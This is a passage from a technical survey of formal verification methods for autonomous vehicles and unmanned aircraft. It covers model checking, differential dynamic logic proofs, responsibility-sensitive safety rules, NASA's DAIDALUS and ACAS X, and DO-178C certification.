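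Other formulas are weaker or stricter than their rules. The rule that a commander must pay attention to fuel levels becomes □◇ B polled(fuel), meaning that the Executive keeps polling the fuel level indefinitely. A program that did this but never used the readings would satisfy the formula. Further formulas require the Executive to have a belief about the fuel level before it taxis, cruises or approaches to land, but they would allow it to set off with the belief that the tank was almost empty. The weather formula is stricter than its rule, which forbids an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio to start a flight there if forecasts predict poor visibility on arrival. In that case the formula requires the aircraft to remain on the ramp forever, so taking off after the fog had lifted would violate it.

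These faults are examples of the semantic gap, and they are fairly easy to find because the team printed each rule beside its formula and justified the translation in a note. An assessor would need the same documentation from a manufacturer.

### A fuel reading that the program forgot to delete

Most of the properties held when the team first checked them, but some did not. One that failed requires the Executive to delete every fuel reading at some point:

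□ (B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the message number. If an old reading is still in the database when the next one arrives, the Executive has two beliefs about its fuel and may approve a route that needs more fuel than it has.

Agent JPF reported the violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. Its output showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh, in Shetland, at the end of its mission, with a fuel reading still in the database. The team therefore looked first at the plans for approach and landing, but these were correct. The Executive received readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two. It did not delete the reading at the start, when it was planning how to taxi out. Engineers may still have to search for the mistake that caused a violation, even when a counterexample shows a path to it.

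The repair added a single deed to one plan. Agent JPF then took 1 hour and 58 minutes to confirm that the property held, covering 365 new states. This check took longer than the failed one because the tool had to explore every branch to rule out violations, whereas the failed check could stop at the first violation.

Flight simulation had missed the error because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel for its journey. To expose it, a tester would have needed to run a flight in which fuel was short and the Executive happened to use the wrong reading. Finding this real fault is probably the study's best argument for model checking. However, the check depended on someone thinking to require that the software delete its fuel readings, which no rule of the air mentions.

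### Five hundred feet

The Rules of the Air forbid aircraft from flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission. The team's original environment model did not include positions. A sensor either sent an alert or did not, so the team could prove only that an alert about the 500-foot limit eventually leads to emergency avoidance. They had to build a model that included distances to check whether the aircraft kept 500 feet away.

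They based it on a manoeuvre they had recorded in a flight simulator. An intruder approaches head-on and never changes course. When it comes within range of the sensor, the unmanned aircraft turns right, passes it and turns left to rejoin its route. The model tracks heading, speed, latitude and longitude, keeps both aircraft at a constant altitude and includes only the Executive's plans for detecting and avoiding traffic. The property became

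□ ¬B separationUnsafe

where the model adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. Belief and fact cannot differ here, because the model supplies the true distance.

The model has only one possible run when the sensor range is fixed at 20,000 feet. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that checking it resembles an ordinary test, although the tool examines every step and shows how any failure occurred. They then used Agent JPF to vary the range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all of the roughly one thousand cases.

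The team also compared the model with the simulator. At a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned gradually. When the team added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the closest distance in the model fell to 929 feet. They suggested that the remaining difference of 109 feet might be partly due to the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still left out. When they repeated the check with the improved model, the property again held for every sensor range.

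The model showed more separation than the simulator, which is the dangerous kind of discrepancy. It did not matter here because 820 feet is well above 500, but if the simulator had shown 450 feet, the original model could have "proved" compliance with a rule that the aircraft broke. The simulator is also a model, and the team reported the comparison at only one sensor range, so a manufacturer would need flight tests as well.

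### Detail against generality

A more realistic environment model does not necessarily give a stronger result. If a sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the model checker can try both values whenever the Executive polls it. The result then covers every aircraft that could trigger the sensor, at any speed and from any direction. The detailed model covers only one intruder on one course. If that course never brought the intruder within range, the Executive's avoidance plans would never run, and a formula about how the Executive responds to intruders would hold even though the response had not been checked.

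In *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) warns of the same danger for cars. Assumptions about the car's surroundings can rule out every situation in which the software would have to act, so a faulty design passes verification.

Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail. A coarse model can show that the Executive always responds to an alert, and a detailed one can show that the Executive's response leaves enough room. The detailed model varied the sensor range and could also vary the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but each additional variable multiplies the number of cases. Checking ten thousand combinations of speed and heading at each of the thousand sensor ranges would require ten million cases.

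The team expected that the checking tool, Agent JPF, would also need to go through tool qualification, a formal assessment of the tool, before an aviation authority could accept its output.

### One lane-change requirement, three methods

The Liverpool researchers wrote their agent with verification in mind, but car companies more often have existing software written for other purposes. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, studied such a program at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of automated-driving software. The program tracks the stages of a lane change. It receives an instruction to go left, go right or stay from a strategic planner, and sends commands to another planner that computes the path.

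The team checked one requirement, that a car changing lane always moves to the side it has indicated. They already knew from an earlier study of the same software that the car could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left. The case study therefore compares how three methods deal with a known kind of fault, and does not show how many new faults they would find.

For the method from supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, the team translated the program by hand from MATLAB into a state machine with variables. They wrote the requirement as a second state machine, which enters a dead end if a lane change finishes on the wrong side. The tool, Supremica, combined the two into a model with 1,522,117 reachable states and found in less than a second that it could reach the dead end. It also produced a counterexample 43 events long. (Agent JPF needed nearly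 two hours for 365 states, because it had to execute about 1.7 billion Java instructions to get through them. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a check is.)

For model checking, the team translated the program by hand again, into about 250 lines of TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. The property was

□ ¬(finished ∧ indicated side ≠ side of lane change)

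The tool found a violation and returned a five-step path to it. This path is probably shorter than Supremica's because one TLA+ step can cover a whole function of the original program. The formula applies only when the lane change has finished, so the software would not violate it by letting a car start moving to the wrong side and then abandon the manoeuvre.

The remaining method was deductive verification, in which a tool tries to prove that code fulfils a contract. A contract consists of a precondition, which must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. The team rewrote the program in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for such proofs. One contract for the whole program was not enough, so the team added contracts to individual procedures. SPARK proved most of them but not the one for the lane-change requirement. The team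 could not tell without much more work whether the code was wrong or the proof was incomplete.

SPARK works on source code and automatically looks for errors such as division by zero, which would be awkward to include in the other two models, so this difficulty does not make it the worst of the three. Selvaraj attributes the difficulty to a gap between levels of requirement. The sentence about indicating and moving describes what the whole function should do, but SPARK needs a specification of what each procedure should do, which nobody had written. Selvaraj and colleagues think it would have been better to break the requirement down into contracts before writing the code. Verification can also start before a planner is finished. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* lists a 2024 study by König and colleagues that model-checked a behaviour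 planner during its development.

The study left out sensing, path planning and control, where quantities change continuously or are uncertain. It also relied on translations done by hand, and a mistake in one could hide a real fault or create a false one. The team considered counterexamples the most valuable output for a company and suggested turning them into test cases for the original software. Running such a test shows whether the fault is in the software or only in the model. When a tool finds no violation, there is no counterexample to test, so confidence in the result depends on the translation.

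### Learning the model from the code

Translating by hand is also slow, and developers would have to repeat it whenever the code changed. In *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022) tried to generate the model of the same lane-change program automatically. They used active automata learning, in which an algorithm runs the program on chosen inputs, observes the results and builds a state machine that behaves the same way.

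The team first had to isolate the program from the rest of the car. It called ten functions in other modules, and the team replaced each call with a yes-or-no input. With the three possible lane-change requests, this gave 3,072 combinations of inputs, half of which the team could discard as irrelevant.

L*, the best-known learning algorithm, still failed at first. It tests sequences of inputs, proposes a state machine and then searches for a sequence on which the machine and the program differ. In the longest run, it had made about half a million tests after 13 hours, and it ran out of memory before completing a model. It succeeded only after the team used their knowledge of the design to reduce the combinations to 12. Another algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, can read the program's internal variables, so it recognises states it has seen before. It learned a 37-state model in 68 seconds,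 and the team could simplify this to six states.

The team confirmed that a known bug in the code also appeared in the learned model. This matters because a model without the program's bugs would be useless for finding them. Their other comparisons of the model with the code, by inspection and simulation, were in their words "rather superficial", and they did not use the model to prove any requirement. Selvaraj later explained that even the lane-change requirement had become hard to express, because the simplifications that made learning efficient, such as merging variables, had left no obvious way to mark the unsafe state. Automatic learning can remove copying errors, but people still decide what to leave out of the model, and they may leave out something that the requirement mentions.

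### Verified parts that did not work together

ICAROUS is NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft. Some of its core algorithms, including those for avoiding traffic and staying out of forbidden areas, have already been formally verified. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), Humphrey and Muñoz investigated a problem in the coordination between parts. A module called Cognition decides what the aircraft should do next. It has a handler for each task, such as taking off, following the flight plan or landing, and each handler has a trigger and a priority. The handler that starts the flight plan after take-off did not run when it should have. The developers had worked around this with code that started it directly.

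Humphrey and Muñoz modelled Cognition, the guidance module and the simulation software around them in Spin, and the first two repairs they made each exposed another fault. At first the model ran for ever after take-off without starting the flight plan, because the handler's trigger required a variable to change to "flight" and no part of the program changed it. After they fixed this, the handler ran but kept restarting, setting the same flight plan repeatedly. When they fixed that, they found that landing could interrupt the handler and mark it as done without running its final steps. After the third repair, the model satisfied the specifications they had written for the handler.

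They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code and removed the workaround. This version passed 43 of the developers' 44 tests of whether the modules work together. The failed test was one of nine involving the Traffic Monitor, a module missing from the Spin model. Humphrey and Muñoz had not established the cause, but a repair that is correct for every behaviour of the modelled parts can still fail when the other parts are present.

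The model also left out positions. The aircraft instead took between one and three time steps to reach each waypoint, and the flight plan always had the same length. Spin could confirm that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in the right order, but it could not finish the check for all of them, even with more memory. The model represented ICAROUS as it runs in fast simulation, where everything happens in one sequence. On board an aircraft, the modules run at the same time and exchange messages, and the order in which messages arrive can change the outcome. Spin is designed for that kind of problem, and Humphrey and Muñoz planned to examine it next.

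### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gwendolen and Agent JPF are still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends them for robots whose decisions people need to understand. It notes that the checking happens before operation, so it does not slow the robot down. It also suggests translating the formulas back into ordinary language so that people who do not read logic can compare them with the requirements. This would have made the mistake in the weather rule obvious, because in English the rule reads "the aircraft must then stay on the ramp for ever".

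Other researchers check deadlines with a separate tool. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes an earlier study of vehicle platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control, which used Agent JPF to check the decisions and Uppaal to check the timing. The 2025 paper itself uses model checking for planning. The robot runs a model checker as it moves to find a safe sequence of actions around the obstacles its sensors detect. The plan can be no more reliable than the sensor data, but the robot needs a model only of its immediate surroundings.

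Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded part of Britain's Highway Code on junctions in Prolog and in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. They then tested the rules on simulated vehicles. Such testing can reveal a badly worded rule, but it does not amount to proof.

Every model-checked program in these studies has explicit states or plans that a tool can explore. A large language model that chooses a car's manoeuvres has neither, so *SanDRA* combines the model's decisions with reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could be over the next few seconds.

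## Proving that a vehicle's motion avoids collisions

To prove that a vehicle avoids collisions at every possible position and speed, engineers write a hybrid model, which combines the software's decisions with equations for the vehicle's motion between those decisions. The studies that model-checked decision software, by contrast, mostly left out positions or stepped through them at fixed intervals.

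### Programs that contain equations of motion

Suppose a car has to stop before a certain point, such as a red light. Its software chooses an acceleration a several times a second. Between choices, the car's position x changes at the rate v, its speed, and v changes at the rate a (x′ = v, v′ = a). In differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, a single "hybrid program" describes both the software's choices and the car's motion.

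| Notation | Meaning | Use in a model of the car |
|---|---|---|
| a := * | Give a any value | The planner requests some acceleration |
| ?P | Drop this run unless P is true | Only requests within the car's limits count |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β | The car carries out the request or brakes |
| α; β | Run α, then β | The car decides, then moves |
| {x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0} | Follow the equations for any length of time while v ≥ 0 | The car drives but does not reverse |
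| α* | Repeat α any number of times | The car keeps deciding and moving |

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. A run may end at any moment, even halfway between two decisions, so a proof of [α]P covers the whole journey. Safety claims usually have the form

start → [(decide; move)*] safe

or in words: if the car starts in a suitable state, it is safe however often it decides and moves.

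The free choices make such a theorem broad. If the model lets the planner request any acceleration within the car's limits, the proof covers every planner that stays within those limits, including one that uses a neural network. Tests narrow the theorem, because runs that fail a test are not covered. A test that restricts other traffic or the road is therefore an assumption of the theorem.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. The user enters a formula and guides the proof, and the tool breaks the formula into smaller ones until only arithmetic remains. The prover's soundness depends only on a core of 1,700 lines of code, according to *KeYmaera X*, a page from CPS-VO, a research network on cyber-physical systems. Reviewers can examine that much code closely.

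### How one condition covers all time

A car makes too many decisions to check one by one, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round of deciding and moving preserves. The condition therefore holds after any number of rounds.

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, applied this method to software for driving within a lane. Their safety controller receives acceleration requests from the ordinary driving software. It passes on the safe ones and otherwise brakes as hard as the car can. In the simplest design, the car must be at a standstill if it reaches a critical point. Let s be the distance to that point, v the speed and B the hardest braking. The invariant is

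s ≥ v²/(2B)

which means that the car can still stop in time. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start. The model assumes this, since no controller can save a car that is already too close.
2. One round preserves the invariant. If the car brakes, s shrinks at the rate v and so does v²/(2B), so the inequality stays true. If the controller passes on a request, it has first checked that the car could accelerate at the planner's maximum, A, until the next decision, at most T seconds later, and still stop: s ≥ v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2B).
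3. The invariant implies safety. At the critical point s is zero, so v²/(2B) cannot be more than zero and the car is at a standstill.

At 20 metres per second, with B = 8 and A = 2 metres per second squared and a decision every half second, the invariant requires 25 metres and the controller's check requires about 38. The theorem uses symbols instead of numbers, so it holds for all positive values of A, B and T. The critical point may move between rounds, for example when a pedestrian steps out, but only to a place where the car can still stop. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that, the theorem does not apply.

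Selvaraj and colleagues proved five designs, and the work exposed a mistake that a reviewer could easily miss. One design is less cautious because it replaces the worst case, A, with the acceleration that the planner requests. Suppose the car is moving at 2 metres per second, 0.3 metres from the line it must not cross. The planner requests braking at 4 metres per second squared, and the next decision is a second away. The obvious formula requires only 0.25 metres, so the controller accepts the request. But the car needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it crosses the line. The formula calculates the car's position after a full second, as if the car had stopped halfway through and then rolled back. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate formula for a car that stops before the next decision.

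They also found that a small change to the model could hide the mistake. If the model keeps only runs in which the car moves for exactly one full period, KeYmaera X can prove the faulty design safe.

The assumptions in the proofs became requirements for the rest of the car. The planner must keep its requests within stated limits, and the component that chooses the critical point must leave room to brake. The condition v ≥ 0 suggests a limit on the ODD, because the proof does not apply on a steep, slippery hill where the car might roll backwards. Selvaraj and colleagues also assumed that the car carries out every acceleration exactly, though they acknowledge that real cars have delays and disturbances. The logic can express these, but they make invariants harder to find, and the researchers found theirs by hand.

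### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical definition of safe driving, uses rules for particular traffic scenarios to keep a car clear of moving objects. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each rule pairs a condition that the car can check immediately with a "proper response", a way of driving that keeps it safe from then on. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance and the response is to brake.

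To derive the distance, imagine the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes some time to react and accelerates in the meantime, and then brakes only as hard as is comfortable. The distance d has to make up the difference between how far the two cars travel before they stop:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning |
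|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Current speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | Longest time the rear car takes to start braking |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time |
| b_min | Rate at which the rear car then brakes, which Hasuo defines as its hardest comfortable braking |
| b_max | Hardest emergency braking of the front car |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers as it reacts and speeds up to v_r + a·ρ. The other two are the braking distances of the two cars, as in the shorter-gap formula for traffic law.

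Like that formula, this one compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Hasuo's proof therefore assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one (b_min < b_max). Under this assumption, the rear car in the worst case may go from slower than the front car to faster, but not from faster to slower. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula ensures that it is above zero at both moments.

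Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared (a) during its 1-second reaction time (ρ), then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (b_min). The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared (b_max). The rear car covers 21 metres while reacting, reaches 22 metres per second and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

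If the engineer sets b_min to 8, the rear car needs only 30.25 metres to brake, and the required distance falls to 26.25 metres. The result still holds with equal braking rates because the rear car is never the slower one here. Both distances follow from the same mathematics, but if a car follows at 26.25 metres and its worn tyres allow braking at only 4, it hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 56 km/h. Much of the safety claim therefore depends on evidence about brakes, tyres and road surfaces. A shorter reaction time also reduces the required distance. Hasuo cites an example from Xu and colleagues in which ρ is 0.3 seconds and the other parameters are as in the first calculation, which reduces the distance from 56.5 to about 34 metres.

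### Safety if everyone follows the rules

No following distance protects a car that other vehicles surround and squeeze from all sides. RSS therefore makes assumptions about other road users, based on five informal principles:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Give right of way, and don't take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

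RSS also excludes freak events, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that stops the front car instantly. A front car that hits a stationary lorry stops almost as abruptly, so RSS in effect adopts the reading of "sufficient distance" that requires the shorter gap.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) divides the argument into a conditional safety lemma, which states that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules, and the assumption that they do comply. Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof, which is feasible because it does not have to describe the inner workings of anyone's software.

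Hasuo's group developed a logic for proving such lemmas. It extends Floyd-Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for proving programs correct. A statement {A} α {B} in this logic is a contract like those in SPARK, with A as the precondition of the program α and B as its postcondition. For driving, that is not enough, since a car could hit something on the way and still finish in the right place. The group added differential equations and a fourth part, S, which must remain true throughout:

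{A} α {B} : S

In an RSS rule, A is the condition to check, α is the proper response, S is the absence of collisions, and B can be a goal, such as having stopped at a particular place. The logic also allows joining proofs. If α leads from A to B and β leads from B to C, then α followed by β leads from A to C.

### Pulling over and turning at a junction

An automated car that is about to leave its ODD may have to pull over. The original RSS rules would keep it from hitting anything but would not get it to the hard shoulder. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) describe how their group extended RSS to cover goals as well as safety and derived a rule for pulling over.

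*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the same example. The car has to change lanes to reach the shoulder and then stop at a set location, while keeping the RSS distance from other vehicles. The method splits this into smaller manoeuvres, such as changing to lane 2 and then to lane 3, and works backwards. Whatever must be true before the final stop becomes the goal of the lane change before it, and so on back to the start. This gives the car a condition to check before it begins. If it holds and the other vehicles keep to the rules, the car will reach the shoulder without a collision.

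Junctions are harder because the drivers react to each other and events can happen in many orders. Haydon and colleagues modelled a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car, where traffic drives on the left. The proper response they studied is braking as hard as possible. They described each car's position, speed and reaction time separately, and their software combined the descriptions and worked backwards from the states in which both cars occupy the area where their paths cross. The software needed some simple facts from the user, and within a couple of minutes it derived a condition on the cars' positions and speeds under which braking is safe.

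They then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds. For each, they tried eight ways the oncoming car might accelerate or brake, for a total of 23,328 runs.

| Starting states | No collision in any of the eight runs | Collision in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true | 2,296 | 0 |
| Condition false | 62 | 558 |

The proof predicts the zero. The 62 look like false alarms, although some might have ended in a crash if the oncoming car had behaved in a way other than the eight simulated. Another response, such as accelerating out of the way, might be safe where braking is not. The simulator shared the proof's assumptions, including that the oncoming driver brakes on seeing a car in the way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the condition is not too cautious more strongly than the claim that real junctions would be safe.

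### A machine-checked proof of RSS

Hasuo noted in 2022 that people had proved the existing RSS rules on paper, without a computer to check the steps, and could easily make mistakes in complex scenarios. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to check the rule for following another car. Their invariant resembles the one for stopping at a fixed point:

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max)

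Here x_r and x_f are the positions of the two cars, so the inequality means that the rear car can stop no further along the road than the front car. They also proved that the RSS distance is the smallest that works. If the rear car starts any closer, the worst-case behaviour leads to a collision. A manufacturer that wants its cars to follow more closely therefore has to justify different parameters or different assumptions.

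They proved corresponding results for two cars approaching each other in the same lane, as on a narrow road, where both have to brake. If each travels at 10 metres per second, with ρ, a and b_min as in the first calculation, the cars need 58 metres between them.

Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways movement to future research. A car moving forwards has to stop and change gear before it can reverse, so they could treat each direction of travel separately. A car drifting left can start drifting right without pausing, and the invariants do not carry over straightforwardly. Their theorems therefore cover rear-end and head-on collisions within a lane, but not a car that edges into the next one.

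### Objections to RSS

Human drivers tailgate and cut in, so RSS's assumption that everyone follows its rules is false on most roads. Hasuo accepts that RSS cannot prevent all accidents, but argues that its rules can then be used to determine liability, which falls on whoever broke them. Haydon and colleagues add that enforcing the rules is realistic. A backup controller can make an automated car follow them. The rules for pedestrians are mild, such as not jumping onto a motorway, and law and custom already support them.

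The reply about liability is useful to manufacturers and insurers, but an authority also wants fewer people hurt, whoever is to blame. Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver presumably includes anticipating other people's mistakes. The RSS principle of avoiding any avoidable crash suggests the same, but it is informal, and engineers must express it mathematically for each scenario.

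Perception causes a different problem, because the car checks the RSS condition with measured values, which can be wrong. If the front car in the first calculation is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the rear car needs 4.75 metres more than it calculates. Hasuo points to research by Salay and colleagues and by Kobayashi and colleagues on making the rules tolerate such errors. Extra distance can compensate for an error of known size, but not for a camera missing the front car altogether.

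Having to prove a rule for each scenario may be the most serious practical obstacle, since the number of scenarios is huge. Hasuo replies that even an incomplete set of rules protects a car in the scenarios it covers, provided that the car can switch to the proper response. He adds that a proof remains valid, so engineers can keep using a proved rule for decades while they add others. Deriving rules automatically, as in the junction example, should speed this up. But the car also has to apply the right rule. Haydon and colleagues cite a study in which a simulated car protected by an RSS software library still behaved dangerously at a junction. The library had applied essentially the following-distance rule.

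### Simplified physics

These proofs assume that acceleration is constant between decisions. Strauss and Mitsch point out that adding tyre friction would leave the equations without exact solutions that can be written down, so the proof would need more advanced methods. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) describe the same trade-off in their review, *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*: formal methods can cover an entire space of scenarios, which simulation and road tests cannot, but they use the least realistic models of the three.

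In *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) studied the C-Worker 5, an autonomous vessel for surveying the seabed. They used the theorem prover Isabelle, which they extended to handle the matrices and trigonometric functions that control engineers use. Their initial model treats the vessel as a single point with mass, includes only stationary obstacles and leaves out crosswinds and water resistance. They verified invariants of the vessel's motion but had not yet specified what it does in its collision-avoidance mode, so their work does not show that it avoids collisions. They also simulated the model, aiming to validate it against sea trials.

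### A proved algorithm in an aviation standard

NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) software helps crewless aircraft see and avoid other traffic. It predicts whether two aircraft will come too close, assesses how serious the threat is and calculates which manoeuvres would keep them apart.

NASA's documentation defines "too close" using the concept of "well clear". Two aircraft are well clear if certain measures of distance and time, which depend on their relative position and motion, stay outside set thresholds.

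NASA's formal methods researchers became involved while several definitions of "well clear" were still under discussion. In a NASA presentation, they describe properties that they proposed for any such definition and verified for a family of definitions in PVS, another theorem prover. One property is that two aircraft that hold their course and speed can violate the definition during at most one interval of time. Without it, an alert could end and then start again even though neither aircraft had changed course or speed. SARP, the research panel behind the detect-and-avoid concept, accepted these properties as necessary, and they helped to eliminate two of the three proposed definitions. Formal methods thus helped to determine the requirement itself, which is usually already fixed when finished software is verified.

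The researchers also specified the DAIDALUS algorithms in PVS and verified that they are functionally correct, and NASA released Java and C++ versions as open-source software. A committee of RTCA, an American organisation that writes aviation standards, chose DAIDALUS as its reference implementation of detect-and-avoid, as Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle report in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*. DAIDALUS appears in Appendix G of DO-365, the standard that sets minimum performance for detect-and-avoid systems. Version 2 also serves as a reference for the revised standard, DO-365A. According to NASA's software catalogue entry, *Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*, this version can use several definitions of "well clear", such as a separate one near airports.

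Developers can compare their own systems with a reference implementation. Wu (2018), at NASA, compared an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft, with DAIDALUS. ACAS Xu now has its own standard, and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* instructs readers to use it with DO-365.

The DAIDALUS algorithms predict conflicts by assuming that neither aircraft manoeuvres. They also depend on sensor data from other systems, although Narkawicz and colleagues later added ways to allow for uncertain data. A manufacturer that uses DAIDALUS must therefore still show that its sensors, its radio link and the aircraft's response are good enough.

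### What the ACAS X proofs found

The FAA began developing ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system required on large passenger aircraft. Both systems can tell the pilot to climb or descend, or not to. Engineers based TCAS on the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, they built a model of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a computer used it to score each possible instruction in each situation. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts. The resulting table is too large for a person to check by reading it.

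In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers of ACAS X to check the system. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each type of instruction, they worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a near mid-air collision. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that these regions are safe, and then compared them with the ACAS X table.

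Each region has two descriptions. One covers every future moment of the flight, which suits the safety proof. The other is a set of inequalities about the present, which a computer can check quickly. The two descriptions have been proved equivalent, so a computer can check the inequalities instead of predicting infinitely many possible flight paths.

The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. When the pilot took three seconds to react, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's instruction was outside its safe region although another instruction was provably safe. The other 97.7% include situations in which no instruction met the conditions, so not all of them were safe.

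In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass each other with about 1,000 feet between them vertically. The table's advice is instead not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other one comes within 67 feet of its altitude, with almost no horizontal distance between them. The developers traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them.

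Many of the other counterexamples were less alarming, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow one instruction for ever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines "safeable" regions, in which an instruction is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near collision. Across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, the number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million. Even these are not all dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

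Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They checked only the points in the table, but in flight ACAS X calculates scores for situations between those points. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near. The proofs of the regions also took a lot of skilled work. Some formulas had 18 variables, and most of the effort went into simplifying the arithmetic enough for Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, to finish it. Confidence in these proofs therefore depends on Mathematica as well as on the prover.

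The regions also depend on assumptions about both aircraft. The model assumes that their positions and speeds are known perfectly and that neither aircraft turns. It also assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, which excludes any aircraft that reacts using its own collision avoidance system. The 2015 paper defends this by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time, but an aircraft on a collision course is more likely than most to start manoeuvring. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) objects that such severe restrictions limit the value of the guarantees in real encounters. It instead models the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own moves.

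## Proving the code and counting the proof towards certification

A proof about a braking distance or a table of climb instructions concerns a model, so the assessor also needs evidence that the program on board behaves as modelled on the processor that will execute it. Civil aviation has detailed rules for such evidence, and since late 2011 these have allowed a manufacturer to submit a proof in place of some tests.

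### How authorities approve aviation software

The rules for aircraft software are in DO-178C, published by RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Cofer (2012) explains in *Formal Methods and DO-178C* that authorities certify aircraft, not software, but that certifying an aircraft includes its "software aspects". They accept compliance with DO-178 as one way, but not the only way, to meet the legal requirements.

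Developers assign the software one of five levels, according to the worst that could happen if it failed. Higher levels have more objectives (66 at Level A in the previous version, DO-178B) and stricter rules on how much of the code tests must exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and every condition's separate effect on its decision |
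| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required |
| E | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

Suppose a program brakes if there is an obstacle and the vehicle is moving. Level B requires two tests of this decision, one in which the program brakes and one in which it does not. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the obstacle, and one with only the movement. These show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

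The developers receive system requirements and turn them into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. From these they derive an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. They then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the executable. At each step they have to show that the result complies with what came before and that every item can be traced to its origin. Cofer summarises the goal as software that implements its requirements "and nothing else". (A neural network has no such requirements to trace its behaviour to, so it needs separate guidance.)

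Reviewers usually check the requirements, the design and the source code, while testers run the executable on normal and abnormal inputs, using tests derived from the requirements. Structural coverage analysis is then used to find branches of the code that no test reaches. Such a branch means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code was written without a requirement that calls for it.

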